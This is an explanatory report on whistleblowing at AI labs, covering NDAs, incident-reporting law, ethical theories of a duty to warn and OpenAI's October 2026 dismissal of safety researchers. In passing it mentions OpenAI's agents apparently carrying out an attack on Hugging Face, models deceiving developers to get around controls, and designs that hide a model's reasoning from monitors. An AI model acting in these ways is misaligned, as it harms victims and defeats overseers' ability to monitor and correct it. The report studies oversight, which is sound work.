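Bullock and Arnold describe a case that tests the limits of section 1833(b). A lab finds that users can easily get its new model to plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. Suppose an engineer wants to give the results, which contain trade secrets, to a federal official.

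She needs only to suspect that the company has broken a law, and its false statements may have broken several. Misleading investors can violate securities law, and misleading customers can violate consumer-protection law. California's 2025 act also forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. She probably has immunity if she discloses information in confidence and solely to report the suspected deception.

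Now suppose that the company tells the truth and follows its safety framework, but the full results reveal a danger that nobody considered when writing the framework. The public is no safer than before, yet the engineer can't name a law she suspects the company of breaking. On a plain reading of section 1833(b), she has no immunity.

She could argue for a wider reading. The section allows her to tell a lawyer, and asking whether the release is legal might count as investigating a suspected violation. That argument would help if she really doubted that the release was legal. But if the lawyer told her it was, she would have trouble claiming that she still suspected a violation when she went to the official.

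It is also hard to argue that Congress meant section 1833(b) to cover lawful dangers and simply failed to say so, because it had already written such protections into other laws. Bullock and Arnold point out that the law protects federal employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions.

The engineer's best course may be to write a warning that contains no trade secret. She could say what kind of attack the model can assist and how serious it would be, but leave out the methods. The company would then have a much weaker trade-secret claim, but it could still accuse her of breaking the NDA.

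### Why unenforceable clauses still silence people

GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and specialists at six organisations that deal with whistleblowing or employment practices. The specialists said that courts would probably not enforce very broad NDAs, but that employees may not know this and may stay silent for fear of breaking them. The cost of a lawyer who could explain their rights also deters some people. GAO did not measure how many people keep quiet, so its findings are better evidence of how the chilling effect works than of how common it is.

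Its most concrete evidence comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which investigates consumer fraud and unfair competition. FTC officials told GAO that some people had refused to cooperate or limited what they said because of an NDA. Others notified the company under investigation before answering, as some agreements require, which gave the company time to prepare. The FTC says contract terms that impede its investigations are unenforceable, but it has no power to protect informants from retaliation.

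An employee can reasonably stay silent even if she knows she would probably win in court. Suppose she has $2 million in shares and thinks that, if she speaks out, there is a 5% chance the company will find a way to take them or block their sale. Her expected loss is $100,000 before legal fees. She bears that loss alone, while most of the benefit of her warning goes to strangers.

Stronger enforcement could reduce that risk by making companies remove the clauses. GAO counts 32 SEC actions between 2011 and November 2024 against efforts to impede reporting, an average of two or three a year. Eleven came in the 2024 financial year, a record. The largest penalty was $18 million, less than 0.3% of the value of the shares OpenAI's current and former staff sold in October 2025. The SEC can also seek an order that changes a company's future behaviour, but it cannot reverse a dismissal.

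*Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC has since given less priority to enforcing Rule 21F-17 and that its whistleblower awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. Awards are worth 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. If the SEC collected a $20 million penalty, a whistleblower could receive $2 million to $6 million, enough to replace the equity that Kokotajlo stood to lose. An exit agreement that makes staff give up awards therefore removes one of the few things that could make reporting affordable.

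Silence also makes it harder to judge the warnings that do get out. When OpenAI insiders went public in June 2024, Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that the agreements the insiders had signed might explain why they gave so few specifics. They might also have had little more to report, and outsiders had no way to tell.

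### The employers' case for strict secrecy

Employers can defend strict secrecy on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. Staff who expect a memo to reach the newspapers will be less blunt about what went wrong, and managers will learn less about the dangers. OpenAI's research leaders made a related point after the company dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, saying that their work required "a high degree of trust" in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

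An employer can also point out that insiders make mistakes. They may see only part of a problem, and nobody can take back a published secret. A company with thousands of employees can't predict which of them would judge such a case well. Bullock and Arnold, who support stronger whistleblower laws, accept that a very broad law might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors.

These are good reasons to protect weights, dangerous methods and private conversations, even from a conscientious employee who wants to publish them. They do not justify a non-disparagement clause that covers facts the public already knows. The risk of error is a reason to send a warning to someone who can check it in confidence, such as a competent official. Punishing an employee for a warning also discourages frankness, because colleagues who see it will be careful about what they write down.

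Strict secrecy also leaves the company to judge its own conduct. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The manager who classifies a report as confidential may have made the mistake it describes, and may hold shares that would lose value if the report became public.

GAO's specialists thought that NDAs discourage reporting when they don't name the permitted channels. A lab could fix this by listing in its NDA the agencies that employees may contact and the subjects they may raise with each. The NDA could still protect the lab's secrets, and the lab would give up very little, because it has no legal right to prevent those reports.

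## Whether employees have a duty to warn

A list of permitted channels in an NDA would show staff whom they may contact, but not whether they should. People can easily confuse a lab's duty to report a danger with an employee's permission or duty to report it. Legislators have recently written detailed rules for labs and some protections for employees who choose to speak, but whether employees have a duty to speak remains almost entirely a moral question.

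### What the company must report

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It applies to developers that have used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, or have begun a training run of that size. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff on METR's website, explains that the term covers deaths or injuries from loss of control over a model or from unauthorised access to its weights. It also covers catastrophes of the kind the law aims to prevent, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls.

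The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets fixed deadlines. Meta declined to sign and must show its compliance in some other way.

| Rules | Incident | Deadline for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
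| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027.

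Whether an incident must be reported depends largely on each jurisdiction's definitions. No injuries have been reported from the July attack on Hugging Face, so in California it would probably count as a reportable incident only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls. The attack better fits the European category of a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on 20 July, so the five-day deadline would have been 25 July, but the European Commission was not due to begin enforcement until August.

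In both places the duty falls on the company. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, but the law doesn't penalize an engineer who noticed the incident and told nobody. American law rarely punishes silence by itself. Some professionals, such as doctors and teachers, must report suspected child abuse, but AI researchers have no equivalent duty. Courts apply the federal crime of "misprision of felony" only to people who actively conceal a felony, not to those who merely fail to report one. An engineer who sees an incriminating log and stays silent therefore generally commits no crime, though deleting the log may be one.

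The company still depends on that engineer to report internally, because its deadline starts when it discovers the incident, and courts often treat what employees learn on the job as known to their employer. A lab therefore has a strong reason to require all employees to report incidents promptly within the company. An engineer who ignores such a rule violates her employer's policy, but not SB 53. The law also forbids retaliation against some employees who report dangers, which makes reporting safer for them but doesn't require it.

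### What professional codes ask

Staff who belong to a professional society have also accepted its code of ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society for computer scientists, expects members to "report any signs of system risks that might result in harm". Under its code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act, but careless reporting can also do harm. Members may reveal confidential evidence of a violation only to appropriate authorities. IEEE, a society for electrical and electronics engineers, asks its members to "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".

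The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has the most demanding code. It requires engineers to notify their employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate" if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property.

These codes bind only the societies' members. The heaviest penalty ACM or IEEE can impose is expulsion, which would affect most machine-learning researchers very little. Many NSPE members also hold a state licence, which a licensing board can take away if they break similar rules, but few people at AI labs need a licence. The national council that sets engineering exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because hardly anyone took it.

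The codes also leave an engineer to work out how sure she must be and how much she must sacrifice.

### De George's conditions

Richard De George, an American business ethicist, proposed a more exact rule in 1981 while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces it. An employee may go public about a product's safety if:

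1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has made her concerns known to her superiors; and
3. having got no satisfaction from them, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

She has an obligation to go public only if, in addition:

4. she has documented evidence that "would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company is wrong; and
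5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The requirement of serious harm stops employees from breaking confidences over trivial faults. Going through the company first gives managers a chance to fix the problem or explain what the employee has misunderstood. Requiring documents protects colleagues from a mistaken accusation. It would be harsh to require someone to risk her career for a disclosure that probably won't help anyone.

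Whistleblowers often lack the assurance that the last condition requires. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) counts 12 cases in which the whistleblower doubted that anyone would act on the report, 5 in which this was clearly not a concern, and 13 with too little evidence to classify. All 30 whistleblowers reported, so the sample leaves out people who stayed silent because of such doubts. Under De George's rule, many of these whistleblowers did more than duty required.

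Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, also criticises De George's rule for leaving out the harm that employees may suffer for speaking, and objects more generally to treating whistleblowing as mandatory. He points out that people call whistleblowers heroes, but a hero does more than duty requires, and whistleblowers who had to speak would only have done their job. He also rejects Ross's alternative, a prima facie duty that stronger duties can override, because he thinks it lets an employee who does not want to lose her career pretend that she is staying silent out of duty to her family.

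Bouville then challenges readers to sell everything they own, including their houses, and send the money to starving people. This would save more lives than any whistleblower has, yet almost nobody does it, so he thinks we have no right to demand a similar sacrifice from others. The comparison is not quite fair to the people who make the demand. A lab engineer may be one of the few people who know about a danger and may have helped create it, while most homeowners have no such connection to a distant famine.

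### Davis's theory of complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis made that connection the basis of the duty. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argues that the standard theory, whose best-known version is De George's rule, does not fit what is known about actual whistleblowers. He tests his alternative on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly argued against launching Challenger in cold weather in January 1986. His managers overruled him, and the shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard. Boisjoly's later testimony to a presidential commission came too late to save them, so a theory based on preventing harm has trouble explaining why he ought to have testified.

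Oxford University Press's *Whistleblowing* quotes Davis's proposal that the obligation should "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his account, an employee must reveal what she knows if she learned it through her work, belongs to the organisation voluntarily, and believes both that the organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Both beliefs must be true and she must have good reason for them, but she needs no evidence that speaking will succeed.

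Defenders of the older theory reply that Davis misread the theory and the Challenger case. De George also called his conditions a rule of thumb, so a few exceptions do not refute them.

*Speaking Truth to Power* (Jing, 2023) describes another account, by Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, which treats reporting wrongdoing as part of an employee's role. On this account, an organisation works only if its members perform their connected roles properly, so they have a duty to help it correct itself. This suits an evaluator whom a lab has hired to report failed tests, since reporting them is an ordinary part of her job. But Jing objects that the account assumes an open and well-run organisation. It gives the evaluator much less guidance if the managers who receive her report caused the problem.

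### Two researchers

Suppose a lab has promised in its published safety framework to test, before release, whether each new model can help people make biological weapons. A researcher who ran the other safety tests on the latest model learns that the lab skipped this one. She has the schedule, an empty results folder and a message in which a director postpones the test until after the launch. Her manager and the safety committee have dismissed her concerns, and the model has been on sale for two weeks.

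Her documents would convince an impartial observer that the lab broke its promise, but they do not show that the model is dangerous, which is the first condition of De George's rule. If the previous model came close to the lab's danger threshold, the missing test is alarming, but if it came nowhere near, she may have found only a broken promise. She would also have to go to the board before going public. Whether publicity would then prevent any harm depends on how the lab released the model. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. De George's rule would therefore oblige her to go public only if the model was probably dangerous, the board had refused to act, and the lab could still prevent harm.

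De George was writing about going public, and a less demanding standard makes sense for a confidential report to an official. Such a report does less damage if she is wrong, and in this case it might well lead to action. Kodama and Chen explain that California can fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, so skipping the test may be illegal even if the model turns out to be harmless.

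On Davis's theory, she has a duty to speak even if nobody can withdraw the model. Customers take the tests she ran as evidence that the lab checked the model properly, so her work helps to mislead them while she keeps quiet. But if the person who found the documents designed cooling systems for the lab's data centres, his work would contribute much less to the deception. He would probably have no duty to speak under Davis's theory, although he could prevent the same harm. That is hard to accept, and suggests that complicity cannot be the only source of the duty.

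Now suppose a researcher has no documents, but has studied how fast models are improving and estimates a 10% chance that a model her lab plans to train next year will cause a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about the probability of severe harms from AI, so an impartial observer could reasonably reject her estimate. She also has little evidence that a public warning would prevent anything, since a rival might train a similar model. Under De George's rule, she therefore has no obligation to speak.

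That result is uncomfortable because the rule is more likely to oblige an engineer to warn about a documented fault that will kill fifty people than to oblige a researcher to warn about a 10% chance of a million deaths, which amounts to 100,000 expected deaths. A better condition would be that an impartial observer would find the risk too high to take, even if the catastrophe will probably never happen. The researcher could then meet the condition by setting out her reasoning for others to check, though a probability estimate alone would still not be enough.

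On Davis's account, if the lab is already doing wrong by taking the gamble, the employee is complicit as soon as her work helps to build the model. To have a duty to warn, she must also be right about the wrongdoing and have good grounds for her belief, which is difficult with a model that nobody has trained yet. She also has little to reveal, because her estimate rests largely on public information. Publishing it would not end her complicity if she then went back to work on the model. The harder question for her is whether to keep working at the lab.

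### The argument for a right to warn

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by current and former employees of AI companies in June 2024, asks that employees be allowed to speak but does not claim that they must. It argues that AI carries serious risks, up to human extinction, which the companies themselves acknowledge. The companies know a great deal about these risks that outsiders do not, and they have financial reasons to avoid oversight. As long as governments cannot oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable. But confidentiality agreements prevent employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that may be ignoring the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protections are not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

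The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
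- They would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories limited their last and boldest request, the fourth principle. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should start with the anonymous process once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public. De George would have an employee exhaust the company's channels first, even if they work badly. He also requires a serious harm, whereas the letter requires only that a concern be "risk-related" and sets no standard of evidence. A company could reasonably ask for such a standard before agreeing to the principle.

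Some of the gravest risks may come from legal conduct. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) therefore recommended that California consider the standard for federal employees, who are protected if they reasonably believe they are revealing a substantial and specific danger to the public. They warned against protecting only reports of broken company policies, since a company could then avoid trouble by writing weaker policies. Fining labs for breaking their own frameworks carries a similar risk, because a vague framework is harder to break.

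The letter said that companies had only weak obligations to share what they know with governments. SB 53 has since strengthened those obligations. Large developers must now also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and an employee may still be the only person who can tell an official that one is wrong.

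### Objections to warning

Insiders can be wrong. An engineer who delays a launch over a harmless flaw wastes her colleagues' work and may lose her job for nothing. Bouville observes that people tend to pity her, though they would blame her if they thought she had acted badly. The "reasonably believes" standard also judges a person by what she had reason to think at the time. This defense of a mistaken warning is weaker when she goes straight to the public, because a false alarm can spread before anyone has checked it.

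A warning can also spread dangerous information. Leaving out the method helps, but an official may need it to check whether the employee is right. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office, with procedures for receiving the information, passing it on and acting on it. Companies would have less reason to fear leaks to competitors, and whistleblowers could be more confident that someone would use what they sent. The proposal would work only if the office's staff could understand the evidence and store it securely.

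Some object that a junior researcher has no authority to overrule her managers, who can see legal advice and other teams' results that she cannot, and who answer to the board for the company's decisions. But an employee who sends evidence to a regulator has not overruled anyone, since the regulator decides what to do with it. The objection is stronger against someone who leaks a document to the press to stop a launch. Even so, managers get their authority from the company's owners, and the people a dangerous model might kill never agreed to the risk.

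Leaks can mislead even when every document is genuine. Suppose a researcher publishes one test in which a model helped with a pathogen and leaves out nineteen in which it refused. The lab can respond by releasing the other results, unless they contain dangerous details too. The researcher should include the evidence against her view from the start, and ideally give all the results to someone who can demand any that are missing. Companies also choose which results to publish, so an employee's disclosure can just as easily correct a misleading picture.

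### Staying or resigning

An employee who believes the work is dangerous may decide to stay. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. Judged by the consequences alone, George should take the job. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to weigh.

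The case for staying at a lab is stronger than George's in one respect, since a safety researcher may be able to make the work less dangerous. Whether she does depends on who would replace her. Her presence makes little difference to the danger if the lab would hire someone equally good within a month, but leaving could make the next model worse if her replacement would miss flaws that she would catch. She would also lose access to test results and meetings, and much of what she knew would be out of date within a few months. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's failings are often the first to leave, which removes its best critics. He also thought managers listen more carefully to critics who might leave.

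One reason to resign is to avoid complicity. On Davis's view, good intentions do not excuse an employee whose work contributes to serious wrongdoing. By staying, she may also help the lab answer critics who call it reckless, because it can point to its respected safety team. If her shares are about to vest, she has a financial reason to accept the argument for staying. That argument may still be right, but she should ask whether it would convince her if her shares were worth nothing.

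Outsiders learn little from a resignation if they never hear the reason for it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, after learning in late 1944 that Germany had given up its own attempt. He had to agree not to discuss his reasons with colleagues, who heard that he was worried about his wife in Poland. Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, by contrast, said publicly why they had left OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively.

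Bouville quotes an engineering ethics textbook's claim that protest is often most effective after resignation. If so, he argues, an employee must either sacrifice everything or make a smaller sacrifice that achieves nothing. Evan Hubinger's case suggests that employees sometimes have a better option, since he publicly backed Coxon's warning while still working at Anthropic. But Hubinger was stating an opinion about AI in general, and an employee who wants to publish a secret test result can't count on the same tolerance.

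Leaving does not undo past work either. A researcher's method stays in the lab's models after she has gone, and if she knows that it contributes to a serious wrong, she may still have a duty to report that wrong. Someone who stays can guard against drifting by deciding in advance what would make her leave. She might decide to resign if the lab releases a model that has failed its own biological weapons test, and tell a friend outside the company. Telling the friend reveals nothing confidential, because the lab's framework is public. If the lab later announces such a release and she says she only wants to wait for her next vesting date, the friend can remind her of her decision.

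## Talking to outside evaluators: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Some AI labs ask employees to discuss safety problems with outsiders. Tomek Korbak had such a job at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and he says the company dismissed him for the way he did it. OpenAI says that he and two colleagues mishandled sensitive information. Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter, but the dispute shows how an employee's duty to speak openly with outsiders can conflict with the duty to keep company information secret.

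### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

After the July attack, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate what its agents had done. Hindustan Times reports that the investigation's scope caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team working with METR. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he calls himself the company's "main technical point of contact".

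METR hired Ryan Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the agents' logs. He was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and had publicly called for an investigation. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time.

Mikita Balesni, another OpenAI safety researcher, was in touch with Greenblatt about a different subject, models' written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer, and staff read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. That summer, people at several AI companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Greenblatt drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs, and by August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says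 he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". But he acknowledged early that month that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

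Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Its security team questioned several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The dismissals became public on 1 October.

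### The two accounts

OpenAI's spokesperson first said that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders added that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published the day before. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The company told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

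The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company and received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says OpenAI told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni says the company accused him on his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property.

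In their letter, quoted by Financial Express, the researchers wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. They also wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak believed he was following them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

Both accounts could be largely true. An employee can mishandle information without leaking it, for example by discussing logs that METR is allowed to see in an unapproved app that erases the conversation. The employee would then have broken a policy, as OpenAI says, but would be right that no secret reached anyone who shouldn't have it. Dismissal would still seem harsh for a company that says it forgives honest mistakes. OpenAI's reference to a further breach suggests something worse, but outsiders can't assess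 that accusation because OpenAI hasn't described it.

The company has a fair reason to say little in public, since a full description of leaked material could repeat the leak. It could still have given each researcher a confidential written explanation.

No outsider has verified what the Signal chats contained, what OpenAI authorised Balesni to discuss, or who spoke to The Information. The inquiry began with The Information's article, but OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three of being the source.

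### Jasmine Wang's dismissal

Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting work. Nearly a year before her dismissal, when she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. Her phone's mail app mixed the executive's messages with her own. In September she opened a sensitive one by mistake, told the executive immediately and again asked IT to end her access.

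OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang is accused of. The accusation may concern what she did with something she read, but she says she shared it with nobody. A copy of her earlier request to IT would support part of her account, and the mail server's logs might show how often she opened the executive's messages.

Her case has little bearing on contact with evaluators, even though OpenAI dismissed her along with two people whose cases did involve it. She had also signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development. The timing doesn't show that the email charge was false, though it may raise suspicion about OpenAI's motive.

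### Whether Korbak was in a double bind

Korbak had to help METR understand the attack while keeping OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders. He could apparently have done both by answering METR's questions on Slack and asking a senior colleague whenever an answer came close to revealing a secret. If Slack, an approved channel, was adequate for the whole job, he chose to also use one he didn't need.

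OpenAI also had reason to care which app he used. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that METR restricts most of its services to approved devices and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they are authorised to study. A Signal chat on a personal phone would normally fall outside such controls.

The demands would have been harder to reconcile if some of the work could not be done on Slack. The researchers' letter describes Korbak as building trust with the evaluators, and people may be more guarded on a system that one side's managers can read. Suppose an evaluator asked him privately whether OpenAI was withholding an important set of logs. An honest answer might help the inquiry but exceed his authority. Nobody has shown that he faced such a question, and if he had, he could have taken it to Glaese or the board's safety committee.

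A double bind also requires a penalty for failing to meet either demand. Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated. There is no public evidence that OpenAI threatened to punish him for telling METR too little, although doing the job badly might have hurt his next review.

The researchers could also comment on the conflict, at least for a while. Korbak raised METR's access with colleagues, and Balesni took his proposal to senior people. But Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor models. If he is right, the company punished him for speaking up, and his situation was much closer to a double bind. He could have asked to leave the METR team or resigned, at the usual cost in pay and unvested shares.

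On the public evidence, Korbak had conflicting duties under unclear rules, and the penalty for misjudging those rules was severe. His former colleagues may now be in a worse position, because OpenAI expects staff to work with outside assessors and they have seen it dismiss its main contact with one. Korbak says some of them have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear is plausible.

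Several records would help decide the case. The dated policy on outside communication would show whether OpenAI had forbidden Signal when Korbak used it. Any written instructions to Korbak would show how far his job extended, and any written record of Balesni's authorisation would show how far it extended. Any surviving messages would matter most, but the disappearing ones may be gone, which would make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one.

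It would also help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If colleagues used them with METR and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it dismissed these researchers. Its account would be more convincing if it had dismissed employees who did the same thing but had no record of criticizing the company.

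### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Bateson thought a double bind had to recur, and Wang says OpenAI had pushed out other people in suspicious circumstances before her and her colleagues. The best-known earlier dispute concerns Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the team studying how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, after an internal investigation. It was unclear what they were accused of leaking.

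Aschenbrenner gave his side that June, and *OpenAI #8*, a blog post by thezvi from that month, recounts it. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. The alleged leak was a planning document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him the memo was a major reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI has denied that the security concerns he raised led to his departure.

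Aschenbrenner and Balesni each say they removed the secrets from a document before sharing it with outside safety researchers. Balesni also says he had permission to talk to the recipient. Aschenbrenner at least learned which line the company objected to, so outsiders can judge how serious the disclosure was. The line mentioned a planning date, which could interest a competitor but is far less valuable than a model's design or weights.

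Two contested cases in two and a half years don't establish that OpenAI uses leak inquiries to remove critics. Staff who care about safety have more reason than most to talk to outside safety groups, so they may break rules about such contact more often, and be disciplined more often, even if managers apply the rules fairly. Both disputes would have been easier to resolve if, in each case, someone at OpenAI had read the document and recorded a decision before it left the company.

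### The letters to OpenAI

The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies on 8 October. They asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with their peers elsewhere. NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings* reports that they feared the company might use the dismissals to justify ending outside auditors' work. OpenAI replied the next day that it agreed about monitoring and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

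On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a reason to dismiss them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. Full answers would supply much of the missing evidence.

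The members also wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. A letter from individual members does not compel a company to answer or promise anything. OpenAI did reply on 31 August to an earlier letter from Casar about the Hugging Face attack. By early December 2026, no news outlet had reported a reply to the October letter or a lawsuit by any of the three researchers. OpenAI may have replied privately, and an employment claim can take months to prepare.

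### The terms on which evaluators work

Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table uses details from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR's terms under its November agreement may differ from Apollo's.

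| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | From October 2026 | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Four months, under the November agreement |
| Evaluators | Six | One from each organisation | Six |
| Access | Internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
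| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Broad summary of a 61-page report | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow; METR may question them publicly | The evaluators could not disclose them on their own | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The evaluators in OpenAI's summer pilot also had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the building. These precautions protect secrets, but an employee might not speak freely to an evaluator with a company escort present. On 14 October, METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff.

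Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours. But asking OpenAI to confirm a claim may reveal who made it, especially if the claim is about a meeting that only four people attended. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but that won't protect the employee. According to thezvi, former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of the November agreements unacceptable.

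A short statement on redactions gives readers some protection without exposing secrets. After an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where the report noted it, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers of the summer pilot's public summary have no such assurance.

At Anthropic, METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. An architecture is valuable and easy to remember, so a visiting evaluator could take one to a rival without copying a file. But the danger that worried Balesni came from architecture, because it can determine how much of a model's reasoning people can read.

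An Anthropic researcher with the same concern has to guess whether she may tell METR that a planned model will write down less of its reasoning. Anthropic could settle this by letting staff tell METR how much less of a new model's reasoning will be readable and how this affects monitoring tests, without explaining the model's design. METR could then check the claim by testing the model.

### Why staff hold back and which rules would help

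*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses having outsiders check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. It draws on research about audits in other industries, which suggests that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. But employees may also withhold or alter information because they fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think speaking up won't change anything.

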